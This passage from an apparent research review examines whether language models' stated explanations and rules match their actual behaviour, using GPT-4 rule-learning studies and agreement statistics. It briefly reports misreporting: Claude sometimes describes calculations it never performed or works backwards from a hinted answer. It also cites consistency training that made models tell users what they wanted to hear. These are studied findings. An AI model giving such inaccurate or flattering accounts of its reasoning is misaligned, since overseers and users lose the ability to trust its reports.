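| Choosing a reply | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

The researchers had expected explanations written before the answer to do better, because the model then produces its answer with the explanation in its context. They found no clear difference. This is a small reason for caution about GPT-4's stated rules, since coming before the labels doesn't by itself make them a better guide to GPT-4's behaviour elsewhere.

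People also rated each explanation's plausibility, judging its facts and logic. Chen and colleagues compared four explanations for each question, one from each model in each order, to check whether the more plausible ones were also more precise. The average correlation was +0.012 by one standard measure and +0.021 by another (+1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). Different people's plausibility ratings of the same explanations correlated at about +0.38, so disagreement among raters can't fully explain the near-zero result. In the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, Chen and colleagues conclude that optimising for human approval may not be enough to make explanations precise.

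Because of "I don't know" answers, only about 59% of the related questions on StrategyQA were usable, or roughly six per explanation, so each precision score is coarse. With four explanations to compare at a time, a modest relationship between plausibility and precision could have gone unnoticed, though probably not a strong one.

Precision is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Chen and colleagues told the judges to fill gaps with ordinary human knowledge. Suppose a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, but wrongly believes pigs aren't omnivores. The judges would expect it to say that pigs can use chopsticks, so its answer that they can't lowers its precision, even though it followed its own explanation. Precision can also overstate faithfulness. As *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) points out, Chen and colleagues ran the prediction task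 only with explanations, so some of the roughly 80% may reflect what people would have guessed without them.

### Could a model's statement ever be an explanation?

Sarkar (2024) takes a much stronger view in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts another series of tokens. A real explanation would have to draw on what produced the output, such as the model's parameters, activations or training data. Sarkar argues that if the model can't access that information while it writes, its statement can't reflect the information at all. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt doesn't change this, although it may produce a better-argued answer.

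Sarkar calls these statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to explain. Sarkar considers even "post-hoc rationalisation" too generous, since it suggests that the model has reflected on what it did. The worry is about practical consequences. For example, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and the reply was yes. Sarkar proposes that, when asked for an explanation, a chatbot should warn that it can't explain its own behaviour and then offer arguments for and against its answer.

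The warning seems sensible, but the argument for impossibility depends on a large and uncertain assumption. A language model has access to some of what produced its earlier output. When it writes a later word in a conversation, it draws on activations from the earlier words, including those around the point where it chose a label. These activations are gone in a new conversation, but the model's weights are unchanged. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, note that a model could in principle use its weights to simulate its own classifications while explaining them. They also cite earlier evidence that models are poor at this.

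Sarkar's examples of real explanations create a second difficulty. One is LIME, a method that changes parts of an input, measures how the output changes and fits a simple model to the pattern. LIME doesn't use weights or activations. If its report that "blue" mattered to a label counts as an explanation, it is hard to see why the same report shouldn't count when a language model gives it and it is true. We would still lack assurance that the model got it right for the right reason, which is a matter for experiment.

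The deeper problem is that we can't infer what a network can do just from how engineers train it. Claude learned to write one word at a time, yet it plans ahead when it writes rhyming poems, which Anthropic's researchers had not expected. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it had already picked "rabbit" as a likely rhyme before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the internal state for "rabbit", the second line ended in "habit", and when they put in a state for "green", it ended in "green". The training objective doesn't mention planning, but planning helps to predict how poems end, and the network had learned to do it.

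A network could learn to consult its own states in the same way if that helped it predict text or earn reward. But the training objective gives little reason to expect this, because a good imitation of human explanations will usually do just as well. The same Anthropic study found both outcomes in one model. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal ones. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes reported a calculation that the researchers found no trace of, and if they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there.

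Madsen and colleagues found similarly mixed results by testing models' behavior. In one of their tests, the model classifies a text, edits it so that the classification should flip, and then classifies the edited text in a new conversation. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, these edits were reliable for film reviews but not for the other three tasks. Asking the model to list the important words worked on two of those three tasks but failed on the reviews. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that even the successes don't require self-knowledge. If a model classifies and edits texts much as people do, its edits will flip the classification.

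### Base and tuned models as explainers

If human feedback rewards explanations for sounding good, we might expect tuned models to be less faithful than the pretrained ("base") models they came from. Siegel and colleagues compared 34 such pairs. They inserted adjectives and adverbs into questions, as they did with "greyish", 20,000 times for each of three datasets. They then recorded two rates for each model:

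- how often the explanation mentioned the new word when the word had changed the answer
- how often it mentioned the new word when the word had made no difference.

A faithful explainer should have a high first rate and a low second rate. Both are necessary because a model could mention every important word by copying the entire question into its explanation, but that explanation would be useless.

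The tuned models were not consistently better or worse than the base models. They did better on a set of common-sense questions, while the base models did better on a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, like the one about the man sweeping. Explanation length may account for much of the difference. Base models need examples to produce explanations, so the researchers gave them ten with explanations written by people, which the models imitated. Where the human explanations were short, the base models mentioned fewer words of either kind. Tuning made it possible to ask for longer or shorter explanations, but it didn't clearly improve the trade-off between the two rates. Size mattered more than tuning, with larger models in each family giving more faithful explanations.

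These results don't isolate the effect of human feedback, since tuning usually includes other steps, but they do count against the simple view that feedback makes explanations smoother and less true. Siegel and colleagues suggest why feedback might not have this effect. If a question has one natural solution, a capable model will probably use it, and an explanation written to sound human will describe it. The explanation is then faithful without the model having consulted any information about itself. They suggest testing this on tasks with several plausible ways to reach an answer, where a model could not explain itself faithfully just by describing the obvious solution. Rule learning is such a task early in a sequence, when many rules still fit the examples.

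### Training for agreement

Pres and colleagues want developers to stop scoring answers only one at a time. They propose a consistency function, φ, which scores a group of answers by how well they fit together. One version covers a model that has learned to predict something, such as the positions of planets, and is then asked to state the rule behind its predictions. For a stated rule *h* and *K* cases, each with an input *x*ᵢ and the model's answer *y*ᵢ, the score is

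φ = Σᵢ (1[*h* gives *y*ᵢ for *x*ᵢ] − 1).

The score φ falls by one point for each case in which the rule and the answer differ, so agreement is 1 + φ/*K*. Developers could add φ, multiplied by a weight λ, to the usual training objective. Training could then raise φ by changing what the model says about its behaviour or by changing the behaviour to match what it says, and Pres and colleagues see uses for both.

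There is some evidence that ordinary training does not always prevent a model from stating a plausible rule other than the one it uses. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), training on correct answers often raised the faithfulness of explanations by less than 0.01 or lowered it. Training on explanations built from the models' own predictions raised it in most settings.

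Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score by doing something useless, such as stating the rule "nothing is True" in the sorting task and labeling every object False. They would therefore keep the ordinary objective alongside φ. They also acknowledge that consistency might make a model less flexible, and cite a study in which consistency training made some experimental models more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

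A more basic objection is that this φ can reward an unfaithful account. The school method of addition maps 36 + 59 to 95, and so does Claude, so the false account would get full marks. Pres and colleagues describe another version that could do better, in which an experimenter takes activations from one prompt and puts them into another. For instance, putting activations from a prompt about Rome into "Paris is the capital of" might change the answer from "France" to "Italy". The model earns a good score only if its account of how it works explains the change. Unlike r(*x*, *y*), that score depends on what happens inside the network, so two models that wrote the same words could earn different scores.

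## Does close agreement between rule and labels show that GPT-4 looked inward?

The argument for a common representation rests on the 96.3% agreement between the stated rules and the labels, which looks high. To judge it, we need to know how often the two would have matched if they were unrelated. Loo and colleagues don't report that figure, but we can estimate it.

### Agreement by chance

Suppose a system labels objects by the rule "circle and blue", but reports "large and blue" when asked for its rule. Each rule marks three of the 27 kinds of object True. Both mark the large blue circle True, and both mark the same 22 kinds False. They disagree about the small and medium blue circles, the large blue triangle and the large blue rectangle. The rules therefore agree on 23 of the 27 kinds, or 85%, even though the report gets one of the two features wrong.

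Most of that 85% comes from objects that neither rule picks out. In general, suppose one rule marks a share *p* of the objects True and another marks a share *q*. If the rules are statistically independent, so that one rule's verdict is no help in predicting the other's, both say True for a share *pq* and both say False for a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Their expected agreement is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

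With *p* and *q* both at 3/27, this comes to 65/81, or about 80%. The false report scores only five points higher than an unrelated rule that marks equally few objects True. A system that called every object False and stated "large and blue" would score higher than both, with 24 out of 27, or 89%.

Researchers who compare classifiers have a standard correction for this, Cohen's kappa. *LAION-C* (2025), which uses it to compare image-recognition models with people, gives the formula

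κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The system that says "large" when it means "circle" scores 0.25, and the one that calls everything False scores 0. The correction can make a large difference to ordinary results too. When Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, had pairs of people check their test material, the raw agreement was 85.5%, but it was 0.71 on a version of kappa that puts chance at one half.

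The table shows how informative 96.3% agreement would be for rules of different breadth, if the labels and the stated rule marked the same share of objects True.

| Example of a rule this broad | Kinds marked True | Agreement by chance | κ at 96.3% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| small blue circle | 1 of 27 | 92.9% | 0.48 |
| circle and blue | 3 of 27 | 80.2% | 0.81 |
| blue | 9 of 27 | 55.6% | 0.92 |
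| circle or blue | 15 of 27 | 50.6% | 0.93 |

Chance alone can't explain GPT-4's result, because too few of its rules were as narrow as "small blue circle". But the same percentage agreement means much less for a narrow rule than for a broad one, and an average over all the rules hides this difference. The difference matters most for first-order rules such as "the unique object that is a blue circle", where almost every label is False.

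### Agreement between two right answers

Chance is also a weak explanation for the agreement. Re-derivation is a more serious one, in which GPT-4 works out the rule and the labels separately from the same examples and gets both mostly right. Two students who get full marks on a true-or-false test give identical answers without any copying, so a teacher who suspects copying has to look at the mistakes they share.

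*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that accurate classifiers should agree more often than inaccurate ones, even if they work independently. If two classifiers are both perfect, the measure that corrects for this is undefined because there are no errors to compare. So when GPT-4 recovered the hidden rule and also labelled correctly, we can't tell from the agreement whether the rule and the labels came from one source or two.

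The formula for chance agreement also gives a baseline for this rival explanation, if *p* and *q* are how often the rule and the label are each right. Since each label is either True or False, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong. In the propositional part, GPT-4's labels were 93.4% correct by the last quarter, and its stated rules fitted 90.1% of the labels already shown. If their errors were independent, they would agree about 85% of the time. For the first-order rules, the figures were 68.7% and 76.6%, which would give about 60% agreement. The observed agreement was about 96% in both cases.

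These baselines are rough because the two figures in each pair cover different stretches of the task. They are probably also too low, because a network that reads the same examples twice will tend to get the same objects wrong, so its errors would not be independent. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) also warns that the corrected measure still depends on accuracy, even though it adjusts for it. For example, two observers who are each right 90% of the time can't disagree on more than 20% of cases. Still, a gap of 35 points on the first-order rules is hard to explain by shared errors, so the labels and the stated rules were very probably connected.

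### The rule came first

The prompt supplies an obvious connection, since the rule was already part of the text that GPT-4 was continuing when it labelled each object. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, write the probability of an answer that follows written reasoning as a product of two factors. For the sorting task, it becomes

p(rule | examples, new objects) × p(labels | rule, examples, new objects).

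Agreement depends on the second factor, so it can be close to 100% regardless of the first. If a program picked a rule by rolling dice, printed it and then applied it to the new objects, its labels would match the rule perfectly, even though it had no rule for labeling the objects before it rolled the dice.

The program's printed rule would still be a cause of its labels, since changing the rule before the program read it back would change the labels too. The same may be true of GPT-4, which would make this rule-following. High agreement would then be no evidence that GPT-4 had access to a process that existed before it wrote the rule, because agreement would be just as high if no such process existed. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models*, the follow-up from Brown, includes this arrangement among its causal diagrams, with an arrow from the stated rule to the label,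 and notes that the original experiment allowed it.

Writing a rule first doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Zheng and colleagues tested models on MiniSCAN, a small translation task whose rules a model has to infer from 14 examples. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, they got 16.65% of the answers right. When the researchers tested inferring the rules and applying them separately, the models succeeded at both on only 5.32% of the items. The researchers conclude that many of the right answers followed wrong statements of the rule, and that the models also used patterns from the examples that they hadn't stated. GPT-4's labels, by contrast, departed from its stated rule less than 4% of the time. This is a useful finding about how closely GPT-4 kept to its own text, even if it has nothing to do with introspection.

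### Did the question change the behaviour?

When GPT-4 was asked to state a rule, its last-quarter accuracy fell from 98.7% to 93.4% on propositional rules and from 73.7% to 68.7% on first-order rules. If it had been reporting a rule it was already using, the request should not have changed its labels.

GPT-4 labelled the same objects both times, so these figures limit how many of its labels can have differed. Its accuracy on propositional rules fell by 5.3 points, so at least 5.3% of those labels differed. At most 7.9% did, because two True-or-False labels differ only when exactly one of them is wrong, and the two error rates, 1.3% and 6.6%, add up to 7.9%. For first-order rules the limits are 5% and about 58%, so GPT-4 may have labelled many objects differently once it had to state a rule, even though its accuracy changed little.

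The final rules that Loo and colleagues print allow a more direct comparison. The 13 rules they list as a representative sample for the propositional part contradict about 12% of the labels on average, and one of them, "green or (triangle)", gets 47% wrong. When GPT-4 only had to label, its error rate averaged 1.3% across 34 rules, which adds up to about 44 percentage points. The error of "green or (triangle)" alone is larger than that total, and the errors of the 13 printed rules add up to more than three times as much. The comparison is inexact because the fit of a final rule is measured over the whole sequence and labelling accuracy over only the last quarter, but the difference is large. Whatever process produced GPT-4's implicit predictions in the first experiment matched the labels better than the rules GPT-4 stated in the second.

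The drop in accuracy could have less interesting explanations. The last quarter contains about 630 propositional labels, so 5.3 points is only about 34 labels, and getting half the labels wrong on four more rules would be enough to produce it. Loo and colleagues ran each sequence once, at a temperature of 0.7, so a second run would have come out somewhat differently. They also changed the prompt format when they asked for a rule. When GPT-4 only had to label, the prompt presented the earlier correct labels as GPT-4's own previous replies, while in the rule-stating experiment they were part of the user's message. Loo and colleagues mention the first format as one possible reason why GPT-4 did better in their study than in earlier work on the same task. Stating a rule evidently doesn't always lower accuracy by five points, since the March 2025 retest also asked for one and accuracy on propositional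 rules was back at 98.7%.

Other models do lose about this much accuracy when they reason in writing before answering. Zheng and colleagues gave 16 models nine sets of tasks that require finding a pattern in a few examples. Answering directly beat reasoning in writing by 5.1 percentage points on average, and the gap grew with the number of examples on the two tasks where they varied it. They also had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer, so part of the harm comes from putting any text between the examples and the answer. Moving the written reasoning before the examples recovered much of the lost accuracy, but not all of it. The shortest recitation was about 150 tokens, much longer than most of GPT-4's rules, so distance probably matters little for GPT-4. Their second explanation fits GPT-4 better.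 Models were worse at inferring a rule than at applying a correct one they were given, so a model that has to write down a rule may write a bad one and follow it, even though it would have labelled well without one.

### A lower score for a better-founded report

The Bayesian model's agreement is only 90.2% because of noise and voting, even though its top rule helps produce its labels. The dice-rolling program, whose rule reflects nothing it had learned, would score 100%. A higher agreement score can therefore come from labeling by one rule at a time with few errors, rather than from a closer link between the report and what the system had worked out beforehand.

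This suggests one possible explanation for two of GPT-4's results. When GPT-4 only has to label, it may also weigh many possible rules without settling on one. Having to write a rule would then make it commit to that rule. Its labels would match the written rule more closely than they would otherwise match any single rule, but they would lose the benefit of the other candidates. The same should happen to the Bayesian model if it had to print its top rule and label by that rule alone. Without noise, its agreement would rise from 90% to 100%, and its accuracy would probably fall below 99.4%, because its final top rule is not equivalent to the true one in about one case in six. Loo and colleagues did not test this idea on GPT-4, and a network may not weigh rules in anything like the way a Bayesian model does. But if the idea is right, a high agreement score is partly a result of asking for a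 written rule.

### What survives of the argument

Loo and colleagues have a good reply to much of this. They claim a common representation, not that GPT-4 examines its own workings. They want to know whether a network with no built-in logic can form a logically structured rule and use it on new cases. GPT-4 did that if it arrived at "large or blue" from the examples, wrote it down and then labelled by it. Writing the rule before the labels doesn't count against this claim, just as writing down an equation before solving it doesn't count against a student's understanding of algebra.

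The phrase "common representation" can also be read so that the claim holds even if GPT-4 only followed the rule it had written. In that case, some state of the network, computed from the examples, led GPT-4 to write the rule, and the written rule led to the labels, so both stem from that state. On this reading, the claim is probably true.

A stronger reading is that a single state, in place before GPT-4 wrote anything, separately produced the rule and the labels, so GPT-4 would have labelled the same way without stating a rule. This reading would matter to someone who wants to use a stated rule to understand a model's ordinary verdicts. The agreement figure doesn't support it, and GPT-4's lower accuracy after stating a rule counts mildly against it. GPT-4 may well have used its stated rules to choose the labels that followed them, but the study provides no evidence about which hypotheses,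 if any, it applied when it labelled without stating a rule.

### Controls that would decide the matter

The simplest control is to ask for the labels first. The stated rule then can't cause the labels, but GPT-4 could still read the labels and state a rule that fits them. The Brown follow-up tried this with a small Llama model, using five hidden rules and ten sets of 15 examples for each. After the model had labelled a new object, the experimenters swapped the label, for instance from "False" to "True", and then let the model state its rule. The rule changed about 90% of the time. Much of this may be plain instability rather than post-hoc rationalisation, because replacing the new object with another that should get the same label also changed the rule about 80% of the time. In a further test on two hidden rules, the experimenters copied activations from a run with reversed labels into a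 normal run. This sometimes flipped the model's label but never changed its rule, which is evidence against a common representation in that model. According to the follow-up, these results are preliminary and the model is too small to label and state rules reliably at the same time, so the results are weak evidence about GPT-4.

Asking GPT-4 only for labels in one conversation and only for a rule in another, with the same examples in each, prevents either answer from influencing the other. Loo and colleagues could have run an approximate version of this test with the data they had, by scoring GPT-4's labels from the first experiment against its stated rules from the second for the same sets of objects. They would have needed to compare the agreement with the level expected from two mostly correct answers, and to look most closely at the objects GPT-4 got wrong.

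An experimenter could also edit the rule, for example by changing "blue" to "large" after GPT-4 has written it, and then let GPT-4 produce the labels. If the labels switch to the large objects, GPT-4 must be following the text. If GPT-4 keeps marking blue objects True, something other than the text determines the labels, and the case for an earlier common state becomes much stronger. Han and colleagues did something similar with written reasoning. They wrote flawed arguments for 7,186 problems, inserted each one at the start of a model's own reasoning and let the model continue. They called a model's reasoning faithful on a problem if the insertion changed the direction of the reasoning or the answer, and if the output was consistent both with and without the insertion. Across 12 open models, 49.7% of cases failed. Most failures were inconsistencies, such as a model accepting the flawed argument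 and then giving a different answer without explaining why. The failure rate ranged from about 27% for Qwen3-32B to 74% for Magistral-Small, so it isn't safe to assume that GPT-4 would follow an edited rule just because it followed its own.

The remaining control replaces GPT-4's rule with one from another model that has seen the same examples. If the substitute agrees with GPT-4's labels just as well, the agreement reflects what the examples suggest to any competent reader. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a control of this type on explanations. They asked models to make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers,

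(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which has the same form as kappa. Averaged by model family, a model's own explanations scored between 30% and 36%. Explanations from a model in another family that had given the same answer scored between 28% and 33%. A model's own explanation was better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, but roughly nine-tenths of the benefit was available from an outsider.

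For GPT-4's labels, the Bayesian model's top rule could serve as the substitute for GPT-4's own rule. In the propositional part, the Bayesian model's top rules fitted 95.7% of the earlier labels, and GPT-4's labels were 93.4% correct. If the errors were independent, the two would agree about 90% of the time, and GPT-4's own rules would be only about six points ahead. On first-order rules, the same calculation gives the substitute about 65%, against 95.5% for GPT-4's own rules. This lead is large, but GPT-4 wrote those labels directly below its own rule. To show that GPT-4 knew something about itself, its rules would have to keep their lead on labels it gave without having written any rule.

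## Do the rule and the labels still agree when each is asked for separately?

GPT-4 could match its labels to its rule by following what it had just written. Other researchers have removed that possibility by asking models for the rule and the labels in separate conversations.

Any match must then come from the examples and the network's weights, which both conversations share. The model could still produce a match by re-deriving the rule from the examples, but a mismatch would show that the stated rule doesn't produce the model's implicit predictions.

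### People who can sort but can't say how

Psychologists were asking people for both labels and rules long before anyone could ask a language model. In the late 1960s, A. S. Reber began showing people strings of letters that, unknown to them, followed an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letters can follow which. One such grammar produces "vttvtrm" and "xxrvtm". *Concurrent visual sequence learning* (2023) describes the standard version of the experiment, in which participants then judge whether new strings are grammatical. They usually do better than chance but can't explain the rules. Reber concluded that they had learned the grammar without being aware of it, which psychologists call implicit learning.

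*Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of this research, cites an experiment in which people who said they were literally guessing were right 65% of the time, although the figure seems to come from only ten people. Dienes and Berry (1997) describe similar results from other tasks. For example, people can learn to keep a complex system at a target level without being able to tell others how to make the decisions.

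Other psychologists doubted that Reber's participants had learned a grammar. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984), in *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, proposed that the participants were using conscious rules of their own. *A critical reappraisal of the evidence for unconscious abstraction of deterministic rules* (1990) calls these "microrules". Each covers only some strings and is sometimes wrong, but together they could explain scores that are well short of perfect. Someone could be aware of dozens of microrules and still be unable to state the grammar. In *Synthetic grammar learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) had some people study only a list of the letter pairs that occur in grammatical strings. These people judged new strings no differently from people who had studied the strings themselves. Perhaps Reber's participants couldn't state the grammar because they had never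 learned it.

The same doubt applies to language models. A model that gives a poor answer to "what is the rule?" may be unable to access the rule it uses, or unable to put it into words. It may also sort in a way that has little to do with the rule the experimenter has in mind.

### When more than one rule is right

The sequence 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 if its terms are 4*x* + 3. It continues with a second 15 if each term combines 3*x* with 3 by "bitwise or", an operation on the binary digits of two numbers. A model that states one rule but continues the sequence by the other contradicts itself, even though each answer is correct on its own.

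In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) tested three OpenAI models on sequences like this. In one conversation they asked for the next number, and in another for a Python function that generates the sequence. The instructions listed the eight types of function that could occur. They counted the two answers as consistent if the function produced both the original sequence and the next number the model had given.

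| Model | Consistent pairs | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 66.9% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 15.2% |

The last column shows the consistency expected from a model of the same accuracy that picks at random among the valid answers. The real models were far more consistent, and they could not have copied one answer from the other.

This is better evidence than agreement on a task with one right answer, because two correct answers here can still disagree. It still doesn't show that the models reported on themselves. A network that tends towards simple arithmetic will write 19 in one conversation and 4*x* + 3 in the other, and so will most people. The random baseline is easy to beat because it picks the obscure rule as often as the obvious one. A tougher baseline would pair one model's next number with a different model's function.

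Two further results make self-knowledge seem less likely. When Bartsch and colleagues gave the models their own pairs of answers and asked whether they were consistent, the two weaker models answered yes too often and GPT-4 answered no too often. The researchers also told the models to choose randomly whenever several functions fitted, and consistency hardly changed. The models seem to have given the same default answer in both conversations, whatever the instructions. At least text-davinci-003, the one model whose probabilities the researchers could see, had also computed other correct continuations, since it nearly always gave them a higher probability than any incorrect one.

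### When only one rule is right

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduces a test called ArticulateRules. Each input is a short string of words or digits, such as "song rome rain snow paris", and a simple rule determines whether its label is True or False. The 29 types of rule include "contains the word 'paris'" and "contains a digit". The model sees labelled examples and must then label a new string, pick the right rule from two options, or state the rule in its own words.

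A model can't be expected to state a rule it hasn't learned, so for each model the researchers kept only the three types of rule on which it classified best. They then checked its labels on strings they had altered to induce errors, such as by changing "paris" to "parisian". They counted a stated rule as correct if it described the model's behaviour on both ordinary and altered strings, even if it differed from the intended rule.

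| Each model's three best rules | Curie | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, ordinary strings | 93.8% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Correct labels, altered strings | 76.1% | 89.8% | 93.1% |
| Picks the right rule from two | 43.8% | 44.8% | 100% |
| States the rule | 1.0% | 7.3% | 71.9% |

Curie is a smaller relative of GPT-3. GPT-3 labelled almost as well as GPT-4 but stated the rule about a tenth as often, and when given two options it chose correctly no more often than chance. A model can therefore label well without being able to state the rule. The jump to 71.9% may be partly due to tuning, because this GPT-3 was a base model with little training in answering questions. Sherburn and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell from their method whether GPT-4 is introspecting or writing the most likely continuation of the examples.

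*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao et al., 2024) found a similar gap with lists of numbers. A hidden rule might turn [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C], and the model sees five lists before and after the change. The researchers used separate prompts to ask for the rule and for the result of applying it to a new list. With lists of three numbers, GPT-4 stated 47% of the rules correctly and got 68% of the results right. Claude 3.5 stated 44% of the rules correctly and got 79% of the results right, and with lists of five numbers these figures were 22% and 65%. There were a few exceptions. For example, with lists of eight numbers, GPT-4 stated 46% of the rules correctly and got 42% of the results right.

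Li and colleagues conclude that the models seldom rely on a rule to answer. But a model can get the right result from a wrong rule. For the new list [3, 4, 7], the wrong rule "add 7 to B" also produces the correct result, [11, 11, 7]. The researchers tried to exclude this possibility by changing one of the examples so that it broke the rule. Accuracy fell by similar proportions on both tasks. GPT-4o's fell by 74% for rules and 77% for results, and Claude 3.5's fell by 81% and 66%. These drops make lucky guessing unlikely, but they don't show that the two tasks are equally hard, since a model using a partly correct rule would also depend on the examples.

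They also counted how many examples a model needed before it first got the result right and before it first got the rule right. It nearly always got the result first, whereas they would expect a model that reasons from a rule to find the rule first or at the same time. This argument also has a gap, because the examples can settle the result for one new case while several rules are still possible. A model might therefore apply a rule that is wrong in general but right in that case. To interpret a failure to state the rule, we need to know that the examples ruled out every other rule.

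### Rules that the examples settle

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) uses a task in which each item has seven or eight attributes, named x1, x2 and so on, each of which is low, medium or high. The label is HELP or HURT and depends on at most four of the attributes. For example, an item might be HELP when x1 is medium or high and x5 is low or medium. The 48 hidden rules, which the researchers call concepts, come in three forms, with 16 of each. Some require every condition to hold (AND), some require at least one (OR), and the rest require two out of three or three out of four.

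The prompts contained 100 or 200 labelled items, half HELP and half HURT. In one prompt, the model then had to label a new item with a single word. In a different prompt, it had to give only the rule, as a list of attributes with their allowed levels. This second prompt specified the form of the rule and included an instruction to list only the attributes that matter. A program then applied the stated rule to the same new items.

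To check that the examples settled the matter, the researchers went through every possible concept of the same form and struck out any that an example contradicted. After 100 examples, only the true concept remained in 47 of the 48 cases, and after 200 it was the only one left in all 48. Wrong concepts disappear quickly because they have to match the true one on every single example. If a wrong concept mislabels a share *δ* of the items (averaged over the two labels), it survives *H* examples with a probability of at most (1 − *δ*)ᴴ. One that mislabels a tenth of the items would survive 100 examples about once in 38,000 tries. If there are *N* possible concepts and each wrong one mislabels at least a share *δ*, the probability that any wrong one survives is at most

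(*N* − 1)(1 − *δ*)ᴴ.

For this task, the same exercise measures the gap that the *MIRAGE* argument describes. The median number of examples needed to determine the label of one new item was between 7 and 21, depending on the form and size of the concept. The median needed to determine the whole concept was between 14 and 52.

Liu and colleagues tested four models with public weights: Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B. Each range in the table runs from the lowest to the highest score among the four models. Guessing would score 50%.

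| Form of rule | Implicit predictions correct | Stated rule's labels correct | Attributes named (of 7.5 on average) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every condition (AND) | 72–83% | 52–63% | 7.2–7.5 | 0–6% |
| At least one (OR) | 69–80% | 50–51% | 6.9–7.5 | 0% |
| Two of three, or three of four | 67–73% | 51–53% | 6.6–7.5 | 0% |

The rules the models stated can't be what produced their labels, because 67–83% of the labels were right and the stated rules did barely better than guessing. Recovery of almost zero doesn't by itself show that the reports were unfaithful, because the models made too many errors to have been using the true concept. A faithful report would have stated some other rule with the same accuracy as the labels.

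Comparing the two answers item by item gives the same result. Depending on the model, the stated rule gave the wrong label for 32% to 39% of the items the model had labeled correctly. Qwen's labels and stated rules disagreed on 102 items, with the label right on 84 and the rule right on 18. Qwen's accuracy suggests that the comparison covered roughly 320 items, which would put agreement at about two-thirds. Agreement was slightly lower for the other three models. GPT-4's 96.3% came from a different task and a stronger model, so separate questioning does not explain the whole difference. Still, two-thirds is not far above the 50% agreement expected from an unrelated rule.

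The stated rules were wrong in consistent ways. Although the models were told to name only the attributes that matter, they named nearly every attribute, and Llama named every one in every OR concept. When they named a relevant attribute but listed the wrong levels for it, they usually allowed too many. An OR rule that names seven attributes and allows two of the three levels for each would label all but one in every 2,187 possible items HELP. On a test that is half HELP and half HURT, it would score about 50%, as the models' OR rules did.

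The gap also appeared on two standard datasets. On one, where mushrooms are classified by their visible features, Qwen labelled 96% correctly, but the rule it stated was only 67% accurate. On an artificial problem called MONK-1, labels were 65–81% correct and stated rules were 48–52% correct.

### How people compare

*Hero's Journey* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on the same tasks. The player of a text adventure has to defeat a guardian whose class and role determine what is needed. In some tasks this is a particular weapon, and in others an extra step such as drinking a potion before buying the weapon. The player has to infer the rule from accounts of earlier adventures, which contain enough information to work it out.

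The score for playing is the success rate multiplied by a measure of efficiency. If trying every option would take *n* attempts and the player succeeds on attempt *t*, the efficiency is

(*n*/*t* − 1) / (*n* − 1).

The score is 1 if the player succeeds at the first attempt and 0 if the player has to try everything. In a separate prompt, the researchers give the models the same accounts and ask only for the rule. Another model, which the researchers checked against human judges, grades the answer.

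Averaged over eight tasks, people beat the strongest model by 13 percentage points at playing and by 30 points at stating the rule. The two scores were also more strongly correlated in people than in models, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.54. In one task, a single role overrides the normal choice of weapon. People scored 0.78 for playing and 1.00 for stating this rule, while Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 0.60 for playing and zero for stating it.

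This seems to reverse Reber's finding, since here the people could say what they were doing and the models often couldn't. But these rules are short and people were looking for them, while Reber's participants did not know there was a grammar to find. The comparison between people and models is also uneven. Only seven people took part, each on a subset of the tasks. They described the rule after playing, when they had seen what worked, whereas the models described it from the accounts alone.

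The models could have achieved some of their success without using a rule. If the accounts mention only a few weapons, a player can do fairly well by guessing one of those. Zheng, Misra and colleagues varied how many accounts the models saw, and in one task the models' scores followed the odds of guessing correctly this way, not the amount of information about the rule.

### No access, or no words?

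Liu and colleagues' results make it unlikely that the models knew the rule but couldn't write it down. When the prompt included the relevant attributes and their correct levels, the models wrote out 81–100% of the AND and OR concepts correctly, so they could handle the format. They could also apply a rule they were given. When the prompt stated the true concept as a list of attributes and levels, they labelled 64–99% of the new items correctly, and usually more than 95% if they could reason in writing first.

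But the researchers had given the models nearly the whole answer. When the researchers added one wrong level to each relevant attribute, recovery fell in 11 of 12 cases. Mistral's recovery of OR concepts fell from 100% to 16%, even though the examples were still in the prompt and contradicted the wrong levels. So the models were mostly copying what they had been given. They could write a rule and apply one, but they couldn't work one out from the examples. Asking them to reason in writing or to correct their first attempt didn't reliably help.

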